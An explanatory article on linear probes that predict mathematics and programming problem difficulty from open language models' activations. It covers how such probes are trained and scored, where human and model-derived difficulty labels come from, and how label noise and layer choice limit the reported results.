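# Linear probes for problem difficulty in language model activations

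## What it means to read difficulty from a model's activations

A linear probe for problem difficulty is a small statistical model that predicts how hard a problem is from the numbers a language model computes while reading it, before the language model writes anything. "Hard" can mean hard for people or hard for the language model itself, and much of the research concerns the difference between the two. Since 2025, several groups have fitted such probes, mostly to problems in mathematics and programming, using open-weight models, whose internals anyone can download and inspect. These include Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 from 2024, GPT-OSS-20B and the smaller models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 from 2025, and others of roughly 1 to 72 billion parameters. The strongest systems of late 2026 are well ahead of these, and outsiders cannot record their internals, so the results may or may not apply to them.

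### From a problem to a vector

A short word problem from *Can Large Language Models Always Solve Easy Problems if They Can Solve Harder Ones?* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) can serve as an example. John has two houses, each with three bedrooms, and each bedroom has two windows. How many windows are there?

The model first cuts this text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of "unhappiness", which a common tokenizer splits into "un", "h" and "appiness". The model then gives each token a vector, a list of numbers learned in training. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a correction r(x) to a token's current vector x and passes x + r(x) to the next layer. This running vector is called the residual stream, and its value for one token at one layer is an activation,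 or hidden state.

Each layer includes attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, so the vector for "windows" near the end of the problem can depend on the number of houses at the start. After the last layer, the model uses one more linear step to compute a probability for every possible next token from the final token's vector, and then begins generating text.

In the small model studied in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), the last token of the prompt has 29 vectors, one at the input and one after each of 28 layers. Each vector has 2,048 entries, so this token alone gives about 59,000 numbers per question.

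That last token usually comes after the problem's question mark. Chat models take input as a conversation in a fixed format, so software wraps the problem in a chat template that adds a few tokens after it. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) prints some of these endings. For Qwen2.5, the ending is a marker that closes the user's turn, a line break, a marker that opens the next turn, the word "assistant" and another line break. For DeepSeek-R1, it finishes with a tag that opens the model's reasoning.

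Most difficulty probes read these template tokens. In these models a token can draw only on what came before it, so a vector from the middle of the problem contains no information about the second half, while the template tokens come after the whole problem. The template tokens are also the same for every problem, so if John's windows and an olympiad inequality produce different activations at the final line break, the difference has to come from the problems. Some researchers use a slightly earlier position. *No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025), for example, uses the last token of the question itself.

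### The probe and its direction

A linear probe multiplies each entry of an activation by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d + b

Here h is the activation, w the list of weights, d the number of entries and b a constant. Suppose activations had only three entries, and the fitted weights were (0.4, 0.1, −0.2) with b = 0.1. A problem with activation (2, −1, 0.5) would score 0.8 − 0.1 − 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.7. Another with activation (1, 1, 0.5) would score 0.5, so the probe ranks the first problem as harder. Researchers fit the probe by choosing the weights that best match known difficulty labels on a set of training problems, without changing the language model.

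The probe's weights, w, form a vector with as many entries as the activation, so they define a direction in the same space. Adding w to the first activation raises the score from 0.7 to 0.91, while moving the activation at right angles to w leaves the score unchanged. When the probe is trained on difficulty labels, w is a difficulty direction. Steering means adding a multiple of such a vector to the activations while the model runs, to see how its output changes.

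Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues use a cruder way to get a direction, which they prefer for its simplicity. They average the activations for questions the model went on to answer correctly and subtract the average for questions it got wrong. The score of a new activation is how far it lies along this difference-in-means vector, measured from the midpoint between the two averages.

Restricting the probe to a weighted sum tests whether information about difficulty is easy to extract from the activations. The activations are computed from the text and the model's fixed weights, so they contain no information about the problem that the text lacks, and a powerful enough predictor could in principle get everything from the words. But a network's layers can make that information easier to use. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016), which introduced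 the method for image-recognition networks, illustrates this with a photograph of a lion. The file's raw bytes hold more information than the picture, but a person in danger could only use the picture in time. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, the paper's probes misclassified 99% of test images at the input and 31% at the last block of layers. A successful difficulty probe is similar evidence that somewhere in the model, difficulty (or something correlated with it) has taken a form that simple arithmetic can pick out.

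### Two ways to score a probe

Spearman correlation, written ρ, suits labels that come in degrees. It compares two rankings and ignores the size of the gaps between items. Take five problems whose true order of difficulty is 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and a probe that swaps the two easiest and gets the rest right. The rank differences are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, their squares add up to 2, and with n = 5 problems

ρ = 1 − 6 × 2 / (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9.

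ρ is 1 when the probe ranks the problems in the correct order, −1 when it reverses that order, and near 0 when its ranking is unrelated to the correct one. A probe that rates every problem far too hard can still have a ρ of 1 if it ranks them in the correct order.

For labels with two values, such as solved or failed, most studies use AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. If the model solved three problems with probe scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and failed two with scores of 0.6 and 0.2, there are six pairs of one success and one failure. The success has the higher score in five of them (the exception is 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5. AUROC is a better measure than accuracy when a model rarely fails. If a model solves 95% of problems, a predictor that always predicts success is right 95%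 of the time but has an AUROC of 0.5.

### Why researchers looked inside

Language models sometimes fail a problem that is easier than one they can solve, whereas a person who can do calculus can nearly always do arithmetic. Yang and colleagues built over 700 pairs of problems in mathematics, code and instruction-following, in which every step of the easier problem is also a step of the harder one. The problem about John's windows is the harder one in its pair, and the easier one stops at the number of bedrooms. They measured how often a model that solves the harder problem also solves the easier one. The average was 92.2% for GPT-4 Turbo and 65.5% for Llama 2 7B, a small open model from 2023.

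Newer models show the same pattern. *KCSAT-ML* (Park, Kim and Kim, 2026) tested them on 339 mathematics questions from Korea's college entrance exam, using error rates from hundreds of thousands of examinees. Of two models with almost the same total score, one could fail on questions that students also got wrong and the other on questions that students found easy. This is hard to study in the strongest models because they make so few errors. A preview of Gemini 3 Pro, on its high reasoning setting, scored 99.4%.

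Asking models how hard a problem is gives poor estimates, both of how difficult students find it and of whether the model itself will fail. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, had 21 models, from Llama 2 to GPT-5, rate exam questions for which student results exist. The models were given the correct answers. Their ratings correlated with student difficulty at an average ρ of 0.28, and at 0.41 on SAT mathematics, where GPT-5 (0.25) did worse than GPT-3.5 Turbo (0.40). For predicting which questions the model itself would get wrong, the ratings had an average AUROC of 0.56, barely above chance. Zhou and Xu (2026), in *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?*, found that the more recent GPT 5.4 tends to underestimate difficulty on a reading and writing test.

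Early results suggested that the activations hold more information about difficulty than the ratings show. In *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, Lugoloobi and Russell (2025) reached a ρ of about 0.88 with their best probe, on competition mathematics problems with difficulty scores from students' results. Comparing this with the 0.41 for ratings favours the probe, because the questions differ and the probe trained on hundreds of labelled examples while the rating models got none. Training alone can help a lot. In Zhou and Xu's study, a small text model trained on labelled questions predicted difficulty better than any of the large models they prompted, without access to the large models' activations.

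### From "I know" to difficulty

The idea of predicting a model's success before it answers is older than the difficulty papers. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, trained models at Anthropic to output P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer to a question. They sampled 30 answers per question, counted the correct ones, and trained an extra output on the model's last token to predict that share. With a 52-billion-parameter model, they got an AUROC of 0.864 on trivia questions. The same classifier, trained only on trivia, got 0.624 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems.

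Kadavath and colleagues fine-tuned the entire model along with the new output, so their method was not a probe in the strict sense. Their result shows that a model can learn to predict its own success, but not whether the information was already easy to read from its activations before fine-tuning.

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues studied that second question in September 2025, using fixed models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. The direction they found on trivia also worked on other factual questions, where it outperformed the models' stated confidence, but it too failed on GSM8K. Lugoloobi and Russell studied mathematics and code in October, and in February 2026 Lugoloobi and colleagues compared human difficulty with the model's own success rate on the same problems. By June, *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) had extended the approach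 to predicting whether a model's first attempt at a program would pass its tests, with an AUROC of 0.881, compared with 0.657 for prompt length alone.

Later work has also probed activations from the start of the model's reasoning. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), a probe on hidden states from the prompt and the first 48 tokens of reasoning predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.758 in cases where no answer had yet appeared, compared with 0.515 for simple features of the text. However, a fine-tuned language model that saw only the text predicted correctness better than those simple features, and across questions the probe did not outperform every such model.

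### Decoded, used, known

A high ρ or AUROC on new problems supports the claim that difficulty can be decoded from the activations. Decodability does not imply that the model knows how hard the problem is, or that it uses the decoded quantity, so that changing the quantity would change the answer or the amount of reasoning.

A probe can read a quantity that the model doesn't use, partly because of how the residual stream works. Each layer adds to the stream, so a quantity written by an early layer can stay readable through the later layers, whether or not any of them uses it. *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026) studies a model that infers how expert its conversation partner is. A probe read the partner's expertise best at layer 8, but altering the activations there had no effect on the output. The same alteration near layer 36, past the middle of the network, changed the output. The result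 comes from one model and 28 synthetic base conversations, but it counts against assuming that the best layer for probing is the layer that matters.

*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) studies two-layer networks that process strings of nested brackets. Probes can recover how deeply nested each position is. Deleting the directions that encode this depth made almost no difference to performance, whereas cutting one attention link, to the most recent unclosed bracket, ruined it.

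A probe can also mix information the model uses with information it doesn't use. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) split a true/false probe on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open model from Google, into many separate features. Removing the features that mattered to both the probe and the model's behaviour flipped up to 27% of outputs. Removing the same number that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, and removing the same number at random flipped 1%. A difficulty probe could have a similar problem. A model has to represent that a problem concerns complex numbers to solve it, and a probe could get a fair estimate of difficulty from the topic even if no layer computed difficulty itself. The usual remedy, which *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) recommends in general terms, is to remove or change the information and check whether later computation changes as expected,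 and this is the main scientific reason for steering experiments.

A model can use a direction related to difficulty without knowing how hard a problem is for it. The direction might make the model reason for longer whenever a problem looks like contest mathematics, even if the model has no estimate of its own chances. Kadavath and colleagues raised this concern in 2022 about their classifier, which might have learned how hard a question is in general rather than whether the model can answer it. They tested this with two models of equal size and different training data, using only trivia questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. Model A's average P(IK), the predicted probability that it knows the answer, was 0.463 on the questions only it could answer and 0.408 on those only model B could. Model B's average was 0.477 on the questions only it could answer and 0.409 on those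 only A could. The signal therefore contained some self-knowledge, but the gap was only about six percentage points.

The evidence from behaviour is also mixed. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found that when models answered "I don't know" unprompted, they did so mostly on questions toward the failure end of the direction the researchers had identified. This is expected if the models have access to the same information as the probe, but the correlation doesn't show whether the direction caused the abstentions. The near-chance ratings that Li and colleagues collected suggest the opposite, at least about what a model can state when asked.

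## Where the difficulty labels come from

A probe learns to predict its labels, so what it measures as "difficulty" depends on where those labels come from. Some labels are based on how well students or programmers did on the problems, some on ratings of how hard the problems look, and some on how often models fail to solve them. The three kinds agree less than their shared name suggests, and papers sometimes describe a language model's ratings as human ratings.

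### Students' results

*Easy2Hard-Bench* (Ding, Deng and colleagues, 2024) gives numerical difficulty scores to the problems in six collections. The most important collection for probing, E2H-AMC, has 3,975 problems from American school contests: the AMC 8, 10 and 12, the harder AIME, and the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT). The organisers' reports give the percentage of participants who solved each problem, or enough detail to compute that percentage.

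Raw percentages are misleading across contests, because stronger students enter the harder ones. Item response theory (IRT) deals with this by estimating the solvers' ability and the problems' difficulty together. Its simplest form is the Rasch model:

P(correct) = σ(θ − b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

Here θ is the student's ability, b is the problem's difficulty, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A student whose ability equals the problem's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. For a student with θ = 1, the chance is σ(1) = 0.73 when b = 0 and σ(−1) = 0.27 when b = 2.

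Fitting estimates the difficulties from the results. If the entrants to an easy contest have a typical ability of 0 and 27% of them solve a problem, its difficulty is about 1. A problem that 73% of entrants solve in a harder contest, where the typical ability is 2, also has a difficulty of about 1. For multiple-choice questions, Ding and colleagues add a guessing chance c, so that P = c + (1 − c)σ(θ − b). With five options and c = 0.2, a student with a 27% chance of working out the answer has a 42% chance of getting it right.

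The rescaled scores run from 0 to 1. An AMC 10 question about how many cupcakes two people can frost in five minutes scores 0.13, and an HMMT problem about a 16 × 16 table of integers scores 0.78.

These are probably the best human labels in the field, but they involve more assumptions than "fitted to students' results" implies. IRT is normally fitted to a record of which student solved which problem. Here it is fitted to the percentage who solved each problem, which requires assuming that the entrants to a given contest are equally able every year. The percentages also don't show how much stronger HMMT entrants are than AMC 8 entrants, so Ding and colleagues put the contests on one scale using ratings from Art of Problem Solving (AoPS), an online community for competition mathematics, as a reference. Some of the HMMT percentages are for teams rather than individual students. The AMC students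 saw answer options, which E2H-AMC removes, so the model's task is slightly different from theirs.

### Programmers' contest records

Ding and colleagues rated the difficulty of 7,663 problems from Codeforces, a website that runs programming contests. Because contestants improve over the years, the researchers used Glicko-2, a descendant of the Elo system for rating chess players. They treated each attempt as a game between the contestant and the problem, and a problem's rating rises when strong contestants fail it.

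The formula for the expected result of a game, σ(g × (μ − μ')), is almost the same as the Rasch model. Here μ is the player's rating, μ' is the opponent's rating, and g is 1/√(1 + 3φ²/π²), where φ is the uncertainty in the opponent's rating. If φ is 0, g is 1 and the formula is the Rasch model. If φ is 1, g is 0.88, which pulls the prediction toward 50%.

Codeforces also publishes its own problem ratings, which Ding and colleagues used only as a check. They kept only problems with an accepted Python solution, which probably removed some of the hardest problems because Python is slow.

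### Levels assigned by experts, or by GPT-4o

MATH, a 2021 dataset of 12,500 competition problems, gives each problem a level from 1 to 5. Several newer datasets use a 1-to-10 scale that AoPS developed to compare contests. On this scale, a problem's level depends largely on which contest it appeared in and its position there. In the version in *Closing the Data Loop* (2026), the first ten questions of an AMC 10 are level 1, the next ten are level 2, and the last five are level 3, while questions 7 to 9 of an AIME are level 4.

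A problem that never appeared in a contest has no contest position to indicate its difficulty, so dataset builders have used language models to rate such problems. *Omni-MATH* (2024), a benchmark of 4,428 olympiad-level problems, uses AoPS ratings where they exist and GPT-4o ratings for the rest.

*DeepMath-103K* (He, Liang and colleagues, 2025) takes most of its problems from Math StackExchange, a question-and-answer forum. The researchers gave GPT-4o the Art of Problem Solving (AoPS) guidelines, had it rate each problem's difficulty six times, and averaged the ratings. No person rated the problems, and the researchers list possible bias from this method as a limitation.

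Later papers omit this detail. Lee, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models*, trained a probe on DeepMath's levels and described them as manual annotation. *RIDE* (2025), which builds harder variants of mathematics problems, lists the same levels as human-rated difficulty. Lee and colleagues did check that models' accuracy falls as the level rises. This shows that the levels are related to how hard the problems are for models, but not that people assigned them, because good ratings from GPT-4o would show the same pattern.

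GPT-4o may rate something other than how often people fail. One of DeepMath's level 8 problems is a line integral around an ellipse, which looks like an exercise from a university calculus course. On the same scale, problems from the Putnam, a very hard contest for undergraduates, have levels 7 to 9. GPT-4o may have given the integral a high level because the topic is advanced. Li and colleagues also found that language models' ratings of exam questions correlate only weakly with students' results. A probe that predicts DeepMath levels well therefore shows that one model's activations predict another model's ratings of the same text, which is a weaker result than predicting how hard people find the problems.

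### Results pooled from many models

GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, has no student results. Ding and colleagues fitted IRT for its 1,319 test problems to data from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking with problem-by-problem results for over 5,000 models. The resulting labels, E2H-GSM8K, measure pooled-model difficulty. Lugoloobi and Russell call such labels "LLM-derived". A probe trained on them learns which problems models in general fail, and nearly all of the results behind the labels come from models other than the one whose activations the probe reads.

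Ding and colleagues also tested whether such labels match human judgement. They showed 50 students pairs of problems and asked which would be harder for an average high-school graduate. The students didn't have to solve either. The majority view among five students matched the labels on 94% of GSM8K pairs, compared with 74% for a set of science questions and 73% for common-sense questions.

The 94% figure overstates the agreement between the model rankings and the human judgements. The researchers searched for the subset of leaderboard models whose ranking of the problems came closest to the human judgements, and this selection produced some of the agreement. They also used only pairs on which the models' average accuracy differed by more than 0.1, and dropped pairs whose difficulty scores were closer together than their uncertainty, so one problem in each remaining pair was fairly clearly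 harder.

### The model's own attempts

A model's own success rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that are correct. The attempts differ because the software picks each token at random, according to the model's probabilities. Lugoloobi and colleagues took 50 attempts per problem from the smaller Qwen models and five from GPT-OSS-20B, which costs more to run.

They also used three labels with only two values:

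- Greedy success: the model makes one attempt, always taking the most probable next token, and gets the right answer.
- Majority vote, or maj@K: the most common of K sampled answers is right.
- Pass@K: at least one of K sampled answers is right.

Suppose a model attempts a problem five times and answers 12, 12, 15, 12 and 9. If the correct answer is 12, its success rate is 0.6 and it succeeds by both majority vote and pass@5. If the correct answer is 15, its success rate is 0.2, and it fails by majority vote but still succeeds by pass@5. Pass@K is a generous standard. A problem with a true success rate of 0.2 has a 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%, chance of at least one success in five independent attempts, and so of counting as solved.

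All of these labels describe a model under particular settings. When Lugoloobi and colleagues raised GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning effort from low to high, its majority-vote success on three mathematics datasets rose from 86.6% to 92.0%, so some problems went from hard to easy with the same weights. Human labels don't change with a model's settings. This makes them convenient for comparing models, but they can't describe any one model's weaknesses.

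### How far the labels agree

The most careful comparison is in *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo, 2026). They ran 32 models, from small open ones such as Phi-3.5-Mini to Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 500 problems each in programming, mathematics and logic, and fitted a Rasch model to how many times each model solved each problem.

The pooled-model difficulties correlated with Codeforces ratings (the Glicko-2 scores from Easy2Hard-Bench) at ρ = 0.55 and with MATH levels at ρ = 0.42. For the logic puzzles, which involve deciding whether a list of conditions, called clauses, can all hold at once, the correlation with the number of clauses was ρ = 0.56. A probe that reproduced the MATH levels perfectly would therefore have a correlation of only 0.42 with the pooled-model difficulties on these MATH problems.

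MATH's five-level scale explains little of the gap, although Gjølbye and colleagues gave it as one reason to expect only moderate agreement. When a label puts problems into tied groups, the highest ρ that a ranking without ties can reach is √(1 − Σq³), where each q is the share of problems in one group. For five equal groups, that is √(1 − 5 × 0.2³) = 0.98. The pooled scale also depended little on which models were in it, since leaving out any one of the 32 and refitting gave a ranking that correlated with the original at 0.99 or more. More likely, the levels and the models mostly order the problems differently.

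All 32 models behind the pooled labels failed every run on 43 of the programming problems and 30 of the mathematics problems, so the data can't be used to rank those problems against each other. Gemini 2.5 Pro has the highest estimated ability in programming and logic, but in mathematics it ranks below Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from 2024. This seems more likely to be due to trouble with answer formats or length limits than to weak mathematics, and such failures also count as difficulty in the pooled labels.

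DeepMath's levels, which GPT-4o assigned, match the difficulty measured from models' answers no better than the MATH levels do. In *RIDE*, difficulty fitted with IRT to 35 models' answers had a ρ of 0.34 with DeepMath's levels. The models' raw error rate gave a similar figure, so using IRT doesn't explain the low correlation.

In *How Hard is Math?*, Helzerman, Wilson and McLeman (2026) tested whether other measurements from a model's solutions track assigned levels more closely than its accuracy does. They ran six non-reasoning models from 2024 and 2025 on 1,000 problems from *Omni-MATH* and 1,000 from HARP, a collection of American contest problems that also uses the AoPS scale. For each solution, they recorded whether it was right, how long it was, and the probability of its least likely token, a rough measure of how unsure the model was at its least certain point. The strongest of these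 measures had correlations of about 0.35 to 0.40 with the levels. The probability of the least likely token was a slightly better guide to the level than correctness on Omni-MATH and a slightly worse one on HARP.

On 360 Putnam problems, the models' correlations with the levels fell below 0.10, while human contestants' scores still had a correlation of 0.80. Noise may explain some of this gap, because each model made one attempt per problem and the human scores presumably average over many contestants. But noise in single attempts would not hide a trend in the averages, and Helzerman and colleagues found that the models' average accuracy was about the same at levels 7, 8 and 9.

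Even two datasets that use the AoPS scale may not have interchangeable labels. Helzerman and colleagues trained a small text classifier to predict a problem's level from its text and written solution. It predicted the exact level 42 to 57% of the time on the dataset it was trained on, and 29 to 37% on the other. Some drop is normal on unfamiliar problems, but the result is a reason for care in comparing "level 5" problems across datasets.

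### How noisy labels limit a probe

A success rate measured from a few attempts can be far from the true rate. If the true rate is p, the standard error after K attempts is √(p(1 − p)/K). For p = 0.8, this is √(0.16/5) = 0.18 with five attempts and √(0.16/50) = 0.06 with 50. If one problem has a true rate of 0.8 and another has 0.6, five attempts at each will put them in the wrong order 14% of the time and give them equal scores 21% of the time.

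No probe can predict this random part, so the noise caps the correlation it can reach. If V is the variance of the true rates across problems and N is the average variance of the noise, a probe that knew every true rate exactly would have a correlation of √(V/(V + N)) with the measured rates. (The formula is for ordinary linear correlation, but ρ behaves similarly.) The cap depends on the spread of the labels as well as on the number of attempts, as two invented models show:

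| True success rates across problems | Cap with 5 attempts | Cap with 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Average 0.6, standard deviation 0.3 | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| Average 0.9, standard deviation 0.1 | 0.62 | 0.93 |

In the second row, the model solves most problems nearly every time, so the true differences between problems are small. With five attempts, the noise is larger than those differences.

Ties lower the cap further. Five attempts allow only six possible scores, and a strong model will get five out of five on most problems. If 90% of problems have a perfect score and the other 10% share one lower score, the formula for tied groups gives a maximum ρ of √(1 − 0.9³ − 0.1³) = 0.52, even for a probe that ranks every harder problem below all the others.

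GPT-OSS-20B has both disadvantages in the experiments by Lugoloobi and colleagues, with only five attempts per problem and a high success rate that rises with reasoning effort. A lower ρ for this model than for the Qwen models, or at high effort than at low, could come partly from the labels. AUROC avoids the problem with ties because it only compares successes with failures, but sampling noise still limits the score. When the label depends on sampled attempts, a model will sometimes fail a problem with a true success rate of 0.8 and solve one with a rate of 0.6, and a probe that predicted both rates exactly would still rank that pair wrongly.

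The human labels in E2H-AMC are much less noisy. Ding and colleagues print four example problems with uncertainties between 0.02 and 0.09, while the scores across the dataset have a standard deviation of 0.24. If those four are typical, the cap on ρ is about 0.97, not counting any error from putting the contests on one scale. The wide range of contests also raises ρ, because a probe can score well by telling AMC 8 problems from HMMT problems. Within a single contest, ρ would probably be lower. So when a probe predicts human difficulty better than it predicts the model's own success rate, some of the difference may come from the quality and spread of the labels rather than from what the activations contain.

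## How a difficulty probe is trained and where the signal is found

To train a difficulty probe, a researcher runs the language model once on each labelled problem and fits a small regression that predicts the labels from the activations. Deciding which activation to use is harder. A large model produces hundreds of them per problem, and a researcher who tries them all and reports the best result will tend to overstate how well the probe works.

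### The procedure

The most careful version is the one that Lugoloobi and colleagues used in 2026. For human difficulty, it goes as follows:

1. Wrap each problem in the model's chat template, usually with an instruction to solve it.
2. Run the model over this text once, without letting it write anything, and store the activation at every layer for every template token after the problem.
3. Divide the problems into a training set, a validation set and a test set.
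4. For every combination of layer, token position and penalty strength, fit a probe on the training problems.
5. Compute each probe's ρ on the validation problems and keep the probe with the highest.
6. Compute that one probe's ρ on the test problems, once.

For E2H-AMC, the three sets contained 640, 160 and 2,975 problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B has 28 layers and five template tokens, and the researchers tried eight penalties from 0.001 to 10,000, so step 4 produces 1,120 probes and step 6 uses one of them. (The main text of the paper mentions five-fold cross-validation where the appendix has a single validation set. Under either description, the test problems play no part in the choice.)

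The fit in step 4 is ridge regression. It finds the weights w that minimise

Σᵢ (yᵢ − w·hᵢ)² + λ‖w‖²

where yᵢ is the difficulty of training problem i, hᵢ is its activation, w·hᵢ is the probe's prediction, ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights, and λ is the penalty. The first term grows with the prediction errors and the second with the size of the weights. Lugoloobi and colleagues leave out the constant b, since adding the same number to every prediction wouldn't change the ranking.

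The penalty is needed because a probe usually has far more weights than there are training problems. An activation in Llama-3.1-70B has 8,192 entries, so with 400 training problems, infinitely many sets of weights reproduce every label exactly, even if the labels are random. Ridge regression shrinks weights least along the directions in which activations vary most. Suppose the squared values of the training activations add up to 100 along one of their main axes of variation and to 1 along another. Ridge multiplies the unpenalised weight along each axis by s²/(s² + λ), where s² is that sum. With λ = 10, the factor is 100/110 = 0.91 for the first axis and 1/11 = 0.09 for the second, so the probe keeps most of its weight along the first axis and little along the second.

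The learned w is always a weighted sum of the training activations. With 400 training problems, w therefore lies in a subspace of at most 400 of the 8,192 dimensions, and that subspace depends on which problems are in the sample. Two probes can have nearly the same ρ and still point in noticeably different directions, so it is imprecise to speak of "the" difficulty direction of a model.

For two-valued labels, logistic regression replaces ridge regression and AUROC replaces ρ.

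### Sixty models on human labels

Lugoloobi and Russell had used a simpler version in 2025 on 60 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, including base models, chat models, reasoning models and models specialised for mathematics or code. They drew 500 problems from each dataset and divided them into five groups of 100. For each layer and token position, they trained a probe on four groups and computed ρ on the fifth, then repeated this with each group as the test and averaged the five results. Each model's score is its highest average across all combinations of layer and position.

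These are the three highest scores on each of the two sets with human labels. Position −1 is the last token of the prompt.

| Labels | Model | ρ | Best layer | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E2H-AMC | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 0.884 | 38 of 80 | −1 |
| E2H-AMC | Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 0.880 | 61 of 80 | −2 |
| E2H-AMC | Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 0.878 | 74 of 80 | −1 |
| Codeforces | Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 0.811 | 42 of 80 | −1 |
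| Codeforces | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 0.798 | 41 of 80 | −1 |
| Codeforces | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.757 | 16 of 32 | −1 |

(On GSM8K, where the labels come from the results of many models, the best score was 0.58.)

The choice of model makes little difference on the AMC problems. The lowest-scoring of the 56 models tested, a coding model with half a billion parameters, reached a ρ of 0.820. A probe can also predict difficulty from the activations of a model that would fail most of the harder problems. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct had a ρ of 0.851 on E2H-AMC, which includes problems from the AIME, but it solved only 7% of AIME problems by majority vote in tests by Lugoloobi and colleagues.

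Scores vary much more on Codeforces, from 0.524 to 0.811. Instruction tuning seems to matter more here than model size. The base version of Llama-3.1-70B scored 0.649, well below the instruction-tuned 8B model. Instruction tuning raised Llama-3.2-1B's score from 0.571 to 0.677 and improved most of the Qwen2.5 models, though the 14B model's score fell slightly. One possible reason is that these probes read only the chat template tokens. Base models have seen few or no chat templates in training, so they may not encode much information about the problem at those tokens. If so, a probe on the last token of the problem itself might work better for base models.

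### Was the best probe just lucky?

Lugoloobi and Russell scored each probe on problems outside its training set, but they also used those scores to choose which layer and position to report. The highest of many noisy scores is on average too high, because chance probably raised it.

A rough calculation suggests that picking the best-scoring combination of layer and token inflates ρ only slightly. With 500 problems and a true ρ of 0.85, the standard error is about (1 − 0.85²)/√500 = 0.012. An 80-layer model with five template tokens has 400 combinations. If all of them were equally good and their errors were independent, the best would exceed the true value by about three standard errors, or 0.04. The real inflation should be smaller because neighbouring layers have similar activations and every combination is tested on the same 500 problems, so their errors are largely correlated.

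The follow-up in 2026 is better evidence, because its test problems had no role in choosing the probe. On those 2,975 problems, Lugoloobi and colleagues found a ρ of 0.85 for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, 0.87 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and 0.83 to 0.84 for GPT-OSS-20B, depending on its reasoning effort. Both Qwen results were higher than in the earlier study, which found 0.83 and 0.84 with a less strict test. The earlier selection could still have inflated those scores slightly, because the new probes trained on 640 problems rather than 400, which could have hidden the difference. The follow-up also didn't include the model behind the headline 0.88. But a result of about 0.85 is secure, and any inflation would affect only the second decimal place.

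Choosing a probe by its validation score inflates that score more when the signal is weaker or the validation set is small. When the same researchers trained probes to predict whether Qwen2.5-Math-7B would solve AMC problems by majority vote, the chosen probe had an AUROC of 0.881 on validation problems and 0.848 on test problems. For AIME problems, the AUROC fell from 0.867 to 0.679, although much of that drop could be chance because there were only 30 test problems.

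### How much a larger model helps

Lugoloobi and Russell describe the relationship between a model's size and its probe's score as a power law:

1 − ρ = C · N^(−α)

Here 1 − ρ is the gap to a perfect ranking, N is the number of parameters, and C and α are constants fitted to the data. The exponent α was 0.045 for AMC and 0.066 for Codeforces.

These exponents are small. Going from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters multiplies the AMC gap by 70^(−0.045) = 0.83, a reduction of about 17%, which would raise a ρ of 0.83 to 0.86. The Codeforces gap shrinks by 24%. Halving the AMC gap would require increasing N by a factor of 2^(1/0.045), or about 5 million, which would take a model from 1 billion parameters to 5 quadrillion.

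The fit is also loose. The R² for AMC is 0.40, so size accounts for 40% of the variation in the logarithm of the gap. Lugoloobi and Russell call this a strong relationship, but not every model family follows it. The instruction-tuned Llama models improve steadily, from 0.826 at 1 billion parameters to 0.860 at 3 billion, 0.864 at 8 billion and 0.874 at 70 billion. The instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models are flat from 1.5 billion (0.851) to 32 billion parameters (0.850), and only the 72-billion model is higher. The 4-billion Qwen3 model (0.871) scores higher than the 32-billion one (0.852).

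A power law that approaches ρ = 1 is also the wrong shape for noisy labels. If noise in the E2H-AMC scores caps ρ at about 0.97, as the uncertainties printed in Easy2Hard-Bench suggest, part of the gap to ρ = 1 will remain however large the model is. Measured against that cap, moving from 0.83 to 0.86 closes 21% of the gap instead of 17%. Either way, size seems to help a little, but the results don't justify extrapolating the curve to much larger models.

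### Layers and token positions

According to Lugoloobi and Russell, the best probes use middle-layer activations at the final token. In the table above, probe performance peaks about halfway through the network for the Llama models, but at layers 61 and 74 of 80 for the two large Qwen2.5 models.

The final token is a reasonable default but not always the best one. On Codeforces, it gave the best probe for half of the models, and for the other half the best position was among the last five tokens. For the two mathematics sets, the best positions ranged from the last token to the sixteenth from the end. Positions are counted back from the end of the prompt, and their numbers have no fixed meaning across models because templates differ. Position −4 may be a line break in one model and part of a role name in another.

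Lee and colleagues also applied the probe to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's responses to problems of varying difficulty, using the last token of each response when it was cut off at 25%, 50% and 75% of its length and when it was complete. The predictions stayed close to their values before the answer began, and fell only when the response was complete. So the signal isn't confined to the template tokens, at least in this model. The fall at the end could mean that the prediction partly reflects how much work remains, or that the last token of a finished answer is unlike anything in the probe's training data.

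### Attention heads and neurons

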